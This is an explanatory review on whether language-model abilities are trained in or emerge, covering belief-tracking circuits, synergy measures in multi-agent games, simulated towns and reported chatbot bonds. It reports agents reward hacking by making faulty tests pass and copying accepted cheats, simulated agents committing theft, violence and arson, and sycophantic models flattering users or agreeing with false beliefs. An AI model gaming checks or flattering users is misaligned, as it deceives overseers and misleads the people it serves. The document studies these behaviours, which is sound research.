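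Changing these weights also made models worse at copying out a sequence of tokens and at MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The weights are therefore not specifically social, and the result does not show that theory of mind depends on a tiny part of the network. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position embedding, a common method of representing where each token stands in the text. They found no such weights in models that do not use this method, and one of those models improved on the theory-of-mind tasks. A false-belief story is hard to follow without knowing what happened first, so damage to how the model represents order would lower the score.

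### Why the mechanism doesn't settle the origin

Suppose one developer trains a model on thousands of false-belief stories, and another trains a model only on general text. Both models could end up with lookbacks and a router, because these are a good way to answer questions about beliefs. The ability would have been trained into the first model and would have emerged in the second, but a diagram of the finished circuit would look the same for both.

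Prakash and colleagues suggest why lookbacks might develop. A model processes a text before it is clear which information will be needed, so it helps to label information for easy retrieval. Such labels would be as useful for a recipe or a contract as for a story about Bob and Carla, which makes it plausible that belief-tracking is a by-product of this labeling. But Prakash and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and all the models they examined had been through post-training. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether the heads they found formed in pretraining or were sharpened later. Steering the effect of "thinks" in a finished OLMo 2 model had the same limit.

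The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole field, arguing that most studies of circuits examine one model, often at one checkpoint, and neglect what caused the structures they find.

The mechanism can still be evidence that some origins are more likely than others. A circuit that worked only for stories with the exact plot of the Sally-Anne test would suggest heavy exposure to that test. A circuit that also handles Python suggests a more general source, though post-training on false-belief stories could have strengthened existing machinery that served other purposes. Steele and colleagues' results for base models are more informative because they rule out post-training as the source of the router, though developers could still have deliberately chosen pretraining text that produced it.

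### Connecting a circuit to its training

Testing an untrained network would help separate what a model has learned from what its architecture provides. An investigator would give the same stories to a network with the same structure but random weights, then train the same probes on it. Even random weights mix information from different words, and a flexible enough classifier can sometimes extract the right label from the mixture. If the probes did nearly as well on the untrained network, their success on the trained one would be weak evidence of anything learned in training. None of these belief studies appears to have included this control.

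An investigator can look for a mechanism in training checkpoints to find out when it formed. Researchers have done this for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its previous occurrence. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats induction heads as a standard example and describes tracking when such circuits form and stabilise as a core task of the field.

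The closest attempt for a social ability is in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models. One of its projects examined how Pythia 1B answers questions about people's beliefs. A typical prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asks either where James thinks it is or where it really is (New Jersey). Removing one attention head lowered accuracy on the belief question from 86% to 34%, with little effect on the reality question. Removing three other heads lowered accuracy on the reality question from 78% to 21% and raised it on the belief question to 100%. Removing random heads changed little.

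The system then repeated the removals at checkpoints from step 2,000 to 143,000. The effect of removing each set of heads broadly followed the model's progress on the matching question. Unlike the other studies, this one links a mechanism to an ability over the course of training.

It is doubtful, though, that the ability is theory of mind. The prompt states what James believes, so a model can answer by repeating the only city it has just read. The perfect score after removing the three "reality" heads fits this explanation, since the model then mostly answered Los Angeles to both questions. Even much larger Pythia models stayed at chance when Rivière and colleagues tested them on beliefs that had to be inferred. The checkpoints also don't show when accuracy on the belief question first rose, because it was already high at the first one, step 2,000.

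Nobody appears to have traced the mechanism for an inferred false belief through pretraining, but the checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B are public, and Steele and colleagues have already located a slot and a router in the finished base model. An investigator could look for both at each checkpoint and remove them to see when the model's answers about beliefs begin to depend on them. Several training runs would be better than one, since *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites evidence that the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart are in different layers in different runs. If the router separated fiction from fact before the model could follow a mistaken belief, and the answers about beliefs later came to depend on it, that would be strong evidence that the ability to follow mistaken beliefs was a by-product.

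## Testing whether an ability belongs to the group

Studying one network cannot settle a claim about what several agents do together. A team of models may solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, or a habit may spread from model to model. People call these behaviours emergent in the older sense that a whole has a property its parts lack. But the agents might have behaved the same way separately, or might all be following the same sentence in their prompt. Researchers can check by measuring whether the group's behaviour carries information that no member's behaviour carries, or by comparing agents that work alone with agents that can see what others have done.

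### Synergy and redundancy

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit of information. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two separate fair tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and *Y* is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only *X*₁ still has an even chance of guessing *Y*, so *X*₁ alone gives 0 bits about *Y*, and so does *X*₂. Together they determine *Y* and give 1 bit. Information that the tosses give only in combination is called synergy.

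If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are both copies of *Y* instead, each gives the full bit and the second adds nothing to the first. The information is then redundant. Real cases usually mix the two, so a method called partial information decomposition divides the information into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

With more sources, the number of parts grows so fast that the full calculation is impractical for six or more. For larger groups, researchers can use a shortcut called the practical criterion. Let *V* be a quantity that describes the whole group, such as the total of its members' guesses, and let *X*₁ to *X*ₙ be what each member does. The score is

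Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − [*I*(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ now; *V* next)].

The score is how well the group's present total predicts its next total, minus the sum of how well each member's present choice predicts that next total on its own. A positive score means the present total predicts the next one better than the members' separate contributions can account for.

Redundancy can mask synergy in this score. If ten agents always make the same choice, and that choice gives 1 bit of information about the next total, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) therefore treats a negative score as inconclusive.

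A positive score can also occur without any interaction. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, show the result for many rounds, and then toss again. The number of heads in one round predicts the number in the next almost perfectly, providing about 1.5 bits of information, while each coin alone provides about 0.5 bits. Subtracting both coins' contributions leaves a score of about 0.5, although neither agent has responded to the other. Researchers therefore shuffle the data to estimate what the score would be without coordination.

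### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

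Agents that all think alike usually fail. Suppose the target is 87 and there are ten agents. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low, and if they all then move to 9, it is 90, which is too high. The group can succeed only if its members differ, for example if seven guess 9 and three guess 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to keep halving the remaining range.
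- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt included a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

Tested individually, the groups showed little sign of synergy. Only about 21 of the 600 (3.5%) had a practical-criterion score that shuffled data would match less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05), while chance alone would produce about 30. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶).

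Both results can be right if many groups show slight synergy and few show strong synergy. But the shuffling may have exaggerated the combined result. Riedl rearranged short blocks of rounds for all ten agents together, which breaks up each agent's own habits as well as any coordination, so some of the apparent synergy could come from agents repeating themselves. Riedl reduced this risk by removing steady trends over time, and the scores also stayed above zero after a correction based on simple agents that only halve the range.

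Riedl also measured how much information the guesses of three agents jointly provide about the group's error in the next round. The table gives the p-value from testing whether each measure is above zero after correction.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Think about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

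The evidence of synergy was strongest with the plain prompt, but the guesses predicted the group's error only when agents were instructed to think about the others. Even then, a third agent added almost no information beyond that from the most informative pair. The agents were mostly aligned with one another, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

The instruction did not make groups reliably better at the game, since success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the early rounds predicted success alone, though groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl's mediation analysis estimated that the instruction raised success by about 3 percentage points by increasing synergy, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

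Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt, and got mixed results. The combined test of the practical criterion was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or the small Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups mostly failed the game. But Gemini scored clearly above zero on the other test with both prompts that used personas. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, so Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

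The clearest coordination came from the third prompt, which told agents to consider whether others were guessing high or low and to adjust so as to "complement the group". This coordination belongs to the group, because an agent cannot complement itself, but it counts as trained in, because the prompt specified it. The prompt did not specify who should guess high and who should guess low. The agents could not see one another, so that division had to come from their personas, chance differences and the feedback they shared. It is reasonable to say that the division emerged.

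### Should a claim of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas propose that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They argue that people now use "synergy" and "emergence" for so many things that nobody can compare two claims or show that one is false. Under their proposal, a claim of emergence would be false if the measured synergistic information were zero. The proposal also avoids the problem that an ability can seem to improve suddenly as models get larger because of how researchers score a test.

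The same measure works inside a single network. Riedl and Rosas cite a study that found synergy between attention heads mainly in the middle layers of language models. Networks with random weights lacked this pattern, so it must have come from training. Removing synergistic heads also harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads did.

The proposal seems too strict for some group abilities, however. Once every agent in the naming game uses the same letter, any one agent's choice reveals everyone's. The finished convention is therefore redundant, although it is one of the clearest examples of something a group can have and a lone agent cannot. Riedl and Rosas could reply that the synergy occurs while the group is reaching agreement, but someone would have to measure it during that stage.

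A group can also show synergy whether or not anyone specified its behaviour. An exclusive-or circuit has a full bit of synergy because an engineer designed it that way. This is consistent with Riedl and Rosas, who treat synergy as a requirement for emergence, not as proof that nobody intended the result. Their test can therefore support a claim about the group without supporting one about its origin. They even count it as synergy when a chatbot helps a person express knowledge the person already had, because the answer appears only when the two work together.

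Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that critics might prefer plain mutual information, which is easier to calculate, or O-information, which summarises the balance between redundancy and synergy in one number. They accept the use of such measures, but say researchers need to distinguish redundancy from synergy to interpret the results. Other methods describe interactions among three or more parts without identifying what kind of information the parts share, and they see these as complementary. A broader objection is that circuits, teams of models and human–AI teams have little in common. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is an empirical question, and offer predictions that cover all three.

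To apply the theory, researchers must also decide for themselves what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy. The choice of definition changes the amount of synergy even for two fair coin tosses. If *Y* is 1 only when both tosses are 1, the tosses together give 0.81 bits about *Y*, and each alone gives 0.31. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts, here 0.31, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another definition counts as synergy only what someone could disclose about *Y* without revealing anything about either toss separately, which gives 0.31 bits.

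Riedl's results also depended on such choices. The main analysis sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. With three categories, a test for synergy between pairs of agents gave opposite results under two ways of correcting for behaviour that needs no coordination. The table shows the p-values.

| Correction | Plain | Persona | Think about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove steady trends over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
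| Remove what simple range-halving agents would do | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the second correction stricter and trusts its result more. That is reasonable, but someone who used only the first correction would have concluded that telling agents to think about the others eliminated their synergy.

### Agents alone and agents in company

A more direct approach is to give the same model the same task alone and among others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this for reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The study included 17 preregistered experiments, most with gpt-5.6-luna. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they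 could not finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

Vaid traced a higher rate of cheating in teams to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 7% of lone agents cheated, while 33% of agents in teams did so in the first round, when they had no teammate's work to look at.

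| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7% | 44% |
| In a team, with nothing yet to see | 6% | 33% |

The figures come from three experiments that used somewhat different problems, so small differences between the figures mean little. But the sentence clearly had an effect, and there is no sign that belonging to a team did. The team did not cause this first cheating, though Vaid's calling it spontaneous is fair in the sense that the instructions forbade it.

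Seeing another agent's accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat. In live teams, 94% of agents cheated after a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably exaggerates the effect, because teams where nobody had cheated may have been working on problems that were harder to cheat on. When Vaid planted the contents of the record instead, 96% of agents cheated if it contained an accepted cheat, compared with 44% if it did not.

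Much of this effect did not require a teammate. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. A cheat in the record gives an agent a working method, and language models readily reuse solutions they have just read. Approval also mattered. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

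The habit seems to have depended mainly on the text the agent could see. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. The model's training mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

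Vaid's network experiment comes closest to showing something that belongs to a group. In each of 12 networks of 256 agents, one planted agent always cheated, and every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

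An investigator could measure how much the network adds by predicting the spread from single agents' responses, as Baumann and Starnini did for political posts. If the prediction matched the spread in the real network, the spread would still require interaction, but no ability beyond a single agent's tendency to copy.

### Simulated towns

Open-ended simulations are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported that language models had committed crimes in a virtual town. The researchers attributed this to the models having had ample time to evolve distinct personality traits.

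The company Emergence AI built the town, which is called Emergence World. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of it for up to 15 days. Each copy had ten agents that could talk, vote, trade, steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. The roles, rules, tools and starting conditions were the same in every copy, and only the models differed.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
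|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, and 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime continued throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Frequent violence, and every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime and no votes |
| All four models mixed | 3 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |

This is good evidence that the choice of model mattered. It is much weaker evidence that living in a group produced the crime, because no agent lived in the town alone and no control condition removed the links between agents. Agents also had access to live news and the internet. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and describe the overall outcomes as consistent, but their figures come from a single run of each town, and they don't present those figures as proof of what caused the behaviour.

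In the Grok town, agents threw the first punches within hours and five had broken the rules by the end of the first day, which does not fit the explanation that crime needed time to develop. The prompts also encouraged conflict. Every agent had to maintain its Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do so, although it also described physical violence as criminal. The prompt for the "conflict mediator" role instructed the agent to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) re-created the town with Grok agents and found that runs with identical rules varied widely and that the conflict mediator committed 86% to 90% of the crimes in two of its studies. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, since Claude agents with the same instructions committed no crimes.

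Comparing the mixed town with the Grok-only town tests the group's influence more directly. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% when they lived among other models. Akkil and colleagues suggest that their neighbours restrained them. However, Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and a Gemini agent was the conflict mediator. The drop may therefore be due as much to the change in roles as to the change in neighbours.

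One Claude agent, Kade, had the same role in both towns. It committed no violations in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents, and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's behaviour shifts with the norms around it. The numbers alone are weak support, because at the mixed town's rate an agent would have about a one-in-four chance of committing no violations in 1,826 actions. The circumstances are more persuasive, because all three violations were against another agent, Flora, after Flora had burned down Kade's home. Running the mixed town several times with and without an arsonist would test whether such attacks provoke violations from an otherwise law-abiding agent.

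## Judging reports of a bond formed in conversation

Reports about one person and one chatbot can have the same problems as the simulated towns, where prompts influenced the results and control conditions were missing. Since 2025, users have published case studies claiming that a chatbot developed attunement, loyalty or a shared identity over months of conversation. These claims are hard to judge because developers train chatbots to be warm and a long conversation is a long prompt.

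### Two case studies

TD (2025), a professor and conductor, posted a memo dated 19 July 2025, written with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It describes their months of conversation about music, fitness and philosophy. GPT-4o recalled how TD liked the folk song "Shenandoah" to be phrased, and changed its tone as TD struggled to revive a choir. In July it began to write "we" without being asked, and described itself as real "in relationship". The memo calls this "relational intelligence without consciousness" and describes it as emerging without fine-tuning or prompt engineering. TD acknowledges that this is one user's experience, not a repeatable experiment. The memo also warns that such exchanges could make some users too attached.

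*Relational Emergence in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) claims to be the first documented case of its kind. Over a long exchange, GPT-4 reportedly became consistent, mirrored its user and showed an emotional attunement beyond ordinary replies to prompts. The case study attributes this to a stable pattern formed through continuity and ethical engagement, rather than to sentience or the user's imagination. The conversation also led to PromptWell, a nonprofit intended to offset AI use by supplying clean water. The revised version omits some spiritual material from the April 2025 draft, including parallels with Jesus.

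We have no particular reason to doubt that these conversations took place. Both accounts are careful about consciousness but less careful about where the behaviour came from. Users can't see how a model was trained, and GPT-4o's agreement that nobody engineered its behaviour is just more output from the same model. The memo answers the objection that this is merely better chatbot design by saying that the behaviour was not engineered, which is the point in dispute.

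### What a conversation can change

A chatbot's reply depends on its weights and on the text it receives. That text includes the system prompt, as much of the conversation as fits, and any notes the service has stored about the user. The text can change from day to day, but conversation normally doesn't change the weights. If a bond seems to last from April to July, this is because the service keeps giving the model earlier text or notes. The memo describes GPT-4o storing TD's preferred phrasing. Another user's case study, *Observations on Long-term Emotional Alignment in ChatGPT*, describes its method as months of "continuous context injection", and that term fairly describes all these cases.

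Developers do change the weights, but for everyone at once. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year to May 2025, all involving new post-training. If a user notices a new tone after months of conversation, an update may be the cause. Users' ratings can also influence later training, but only as part of a large pool.

The text of a conversation can by itself have a large effect on a model's answers. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages. They then used each finished dialogue as context for a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Across six models, average scores rose on all four scales, although the weights had not changed.

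*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a history with a real user affects a model's sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without this history, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of the user, raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

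Some of this effect did not depend on the user, since an invented conversation raised the measure by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini. But explanations of political topics moved closer to a user's own views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation history. Users who report attunement may therefore be right that the model is responding to them in particular, even if nothing in the model has changed.

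### Trained sources of warmth and agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how user ratings can produce sycophancy. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. A failed update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

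The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. OpenAI also saw cases in which user memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

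The withdrawn update can't explain TD's experience, because it was live for only a few days and the "we" appeared in July. But if the main reward had been limiting sycophancy, then GPT-4o already had the tendency before the update and did not need months with one person to acquire it.

Developers also say openly that they aim for warmth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes ChatGPT's default personality as designed to be useful and supportive, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) advertises a "warmer" model. In its description of "character training", Anthropic lists traits it gives Claude, including wanting a warm relationship with the people it talks to. Claude writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic uses the rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies in later training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a longer description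 of the intended character, is also crucial to training. Outsiders can now do something similar with the method made public in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025).

The best evidence of what training a model to be warm does comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which gives the final results of an experiment in fine-tuning five models on warmer versions of real replies. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap also depended on what the user said.

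| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Fine-tuning in general didn't cause the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

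The rewritten replies contained more empathy, validation and inclusive pronouns, so training for warmth would be expected to encourage the "we" that struck TD. But "we" is also common in philosophical writing, and GPT-4o used it in that context. The rewrites were meant to preserve the content of each reply, yet the models also became more likely to agree with false statements. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it never trained a model to side with users, yet have caused the model to do so by training its tone.

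### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic has reported social behaviour that it did not intend to train. For its Claude 4 system card of May 2025, it connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or near-silence. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

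The drift also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not moved on to spiritual themes. Anthropic calls the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to settle into, and writes that it "emerged without intentional training".

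Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that when Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, the model took on a character with a slight leaning towards spirituality. The leaning doesn't show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when two copies of Claude talk, because each builds on what the other has written. If each message were 5% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 11 times as effusive after 50 steps (1.05⁵⁰).

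In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with two Anthropic researchers, Sam Bowman said this account is about right. His colleague Kyle Fish was surprised that this one tendency dominates so consistently. The interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that a tendency that feeds on itself should make the conversation ever more manic, whereas these conversations become calm and almost empty. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases. Bowman also warned that comparing versions of Claude can't settle the cause, because the versions differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

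Other models develop other habits, as one would expect if conversation amplifies a model's existing tendencies. In the experiments behind the post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and frameworks. When asked to talk about climbing, they ended up repeating a line about gym grades to each other. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found that pairs of different models also fell into repetitive loops, within 25 turns for 35 of 50 opening sentences.

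The spiritual version also appears in models other than Claude Opus 4. Lopez-Sola and colleagues saw it in four of the seven models they tested: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a newer Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that it comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from any particular model. But Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not show it, so the model must matter as well. The newer models may also have been trained on text about Claude's behaviour, which people had discussed widely online by then.

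The attractor post has some evidence about when the style forms. Its experiments ran five conversations between copies of the model at each checkpoint of OLMo 3, a successor to the OLMo 2 models. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies repeated empty offers of help. Meditative exchanges became common during reinforcement learning, and by step 2,300 they dominated four of the five conversations. This suggests that the style forms in post-training, but the sample is small, and the released models had no consistent end state.

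So probably the warmth was trained in and its growth into spiritual talk emerged from the interaction. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could use an open method of character training to give one base model several different characters, then let copies of each talk among themselves. If only the warm and curious characters drifted into spiritual talk, this explanation would be much better supported.

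### A protocol for testing a reported bond

A user who believes that a bond has formed can test where it came from. The test requires the full transcript, any stored memories and custom instructions, and the name of the model version. The user first decides which behaviours count, such as writing "we", mentioning shared experiences or being willing to disagree. They then write about 20 new messages like those they normally send, including a few that contain a factual mistake. They send each message in a separate chat under each of the conditions below, so that no answer can influence the next.

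| Condition | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance with no history or memory | Equally warm | The model's post-training |
| | Much less warm | The conversation or stored memory |
| Fresh instance with the transcript pasted in | The bond returns at once | The text, with no lasting change in the model |
| Another company's model with the same transcript | Continues the bond | The text, or training that both models share |
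| | Does not | The original model's own post-training |
| Base model with the same transcript | Continues the bond | Pretraining and imitation of the text |
| The user's history with its exchanges shuffled | No difference | The amount of warm or personal text |
| | Weaker bond | The way the conversation developed |
| A different user's history | Equally attuned | General warmth, not attunement to this user |

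A comment on the LessWrong copy of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes an informal version of the first comparison. Two fresh copies of GPT-4o talking to each other produced dull plans for consulting stakeholders. Another copy, with no persona instructions, talked to an established GPT-4o persona called Fi and wrote about sanctuary and stillness in Fi's mystical style. This was one person's trial, but it suggests that a model can take up such a relationship from its partner's text without months of shared history.

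Some of the conditions need their own controls. The base model will see a transcript full of replies from a post-trained chatbot, and it may copy their tone. Rewriting those replies in neutral language, but keeping their content, would show whether the base model becomes warm without a warm example. If it doesn't, this is only weak evidence, as with other failures by base models. Shuffling makes any history harder to follow, so the user should also shuffle an ordinary conversation of the same length and see how much worse the replies get. An unshuffled conversation about something impersonal, such as arithmetic, would show the effect of length alone.

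The user's contribution needs a separate test, because instructions and hints in a user's messages are part of the prompt. In TD's case, GPT-4o called itself real in relationship, TD replied that this suggested emergence, and from then on both treated the relationship as the subject of the conversation. A user can go back to the point before the first remark about the relationship, delete everything after it, and continue with messages that never mention the relationship. If talk of a shared identity doesn't return over several attempts, it probably came from the user's remarks and did not emerge on its own.

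People who don't know which condition produced which reply should do the rating, and at least some of them should be strangers. They can score how warm each reply is and how well it fits this particular user. There is also an automatic measure of warmth, which Ibrahim and colleagues used to follow their models through training. It takes a small language model and calculates

log *P*(reply | "The friend said") − log *P*(reply | "The stranger said"),

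so a reply scores higher if it sounds more like something a friend would say.

The user can take a blind test too. For each of the 20 messages, they see one reply based on their real history and one based on the shuffled version, and pick the one that sounds more like their companion. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. A score that high would be good evidence that the order of the conversation matters, but not that the model has changed.

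The claim of emergence would be strongest if the behaviour was absent from fresh instances, appeared again in new conversations where the user never asked for it or hinted at it, and depended on the order of the conversation history. The result should also hold for several users, because we can't tell from one person's transcript whether the pattern comes from the model or from how that person writes.

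## Weighing the evidence

Several checks on the same ability will produce results that differ in strength and may conflict. Before combining them, an investigator has to decide what "emerged" means, because researchers use several standards and an ability can meet some but not others.

Belief-tracking in the OLMo 2 base models is a good test case because researchers have studied when it appears, how it depends on model size, and some of its internal workings.

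| Standard | Do the OLMo 2 base models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Larger models have the ability and smaller ones lack it | Yes. Without the word "thinks", what the character saw shifted answers by 44 and 58 points in the two larger models, and by 4 points or less in the two smaller ones |
| The ability appears once pretraining loss is low enough | Probably. The 13B model improved late in pretraining, but nobody appears to have plotted this against its loss |
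| Nobody explicitly trained the model for it | Probably, if this means that nobody aimed for it. No, if it means that the text contained no examples |
| Parts of the network carry information jointly that none carries alone | Unknown. Nobody appears to have measured synergy for this ability |
| The network has formed a new, compressed internal description | Partly. The 7B model has a reusable slot and router for simple sentences about beliefs, but it does poorly on the longer stories |

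Only the third standard concerns where the ability came from. A developer could meet the other four by deliberately adding belief stories to the pretraining text of a large model.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* treats several of these standards as partial signs of one phenomenon. It argues well against defining emergence by size. If developers had only ever built large models, nobody would know that small ones lacked the ability, so the definition would no longer apply even though the ability was the same. The paper instead calls a network's abilities emergent because they arise from interactions among simple units, none of which has the ability alone. But a warm tone that a developer trained in arises the same way, so this definition doesn't help establish an ability's origin.

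### The conditions of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter minimum. There must be a new description of the system that uses far fewer variables and still predicts what the system will do. Economists, for example, can forecast a recession from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker. They add that the term usually applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

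- **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description. The larger OLMo 2 models follow beliefs better, but nobody has shown that they are organised differently inside.
- **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description. The 13B model's late improvement might be such a change, but test scores can't establish this.
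- **Compression.** The system uses compressed representations of its own to work more accurately or efficiently. The slot is the best match, because it holds the believed colour whether the text states the belief or the model has to infer it.
- **Novel bases.** The system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build many representations. The marks for "first" and "second" that Llama uses to track characters and drinks might qualify, but the evidence comes from a post-trained model and very short stories.
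- **Generalisation.** What the system acquires on one task helps it with different tasks. The components that handle false beliefs in Qwen also handle old photographs and copied variables in code.

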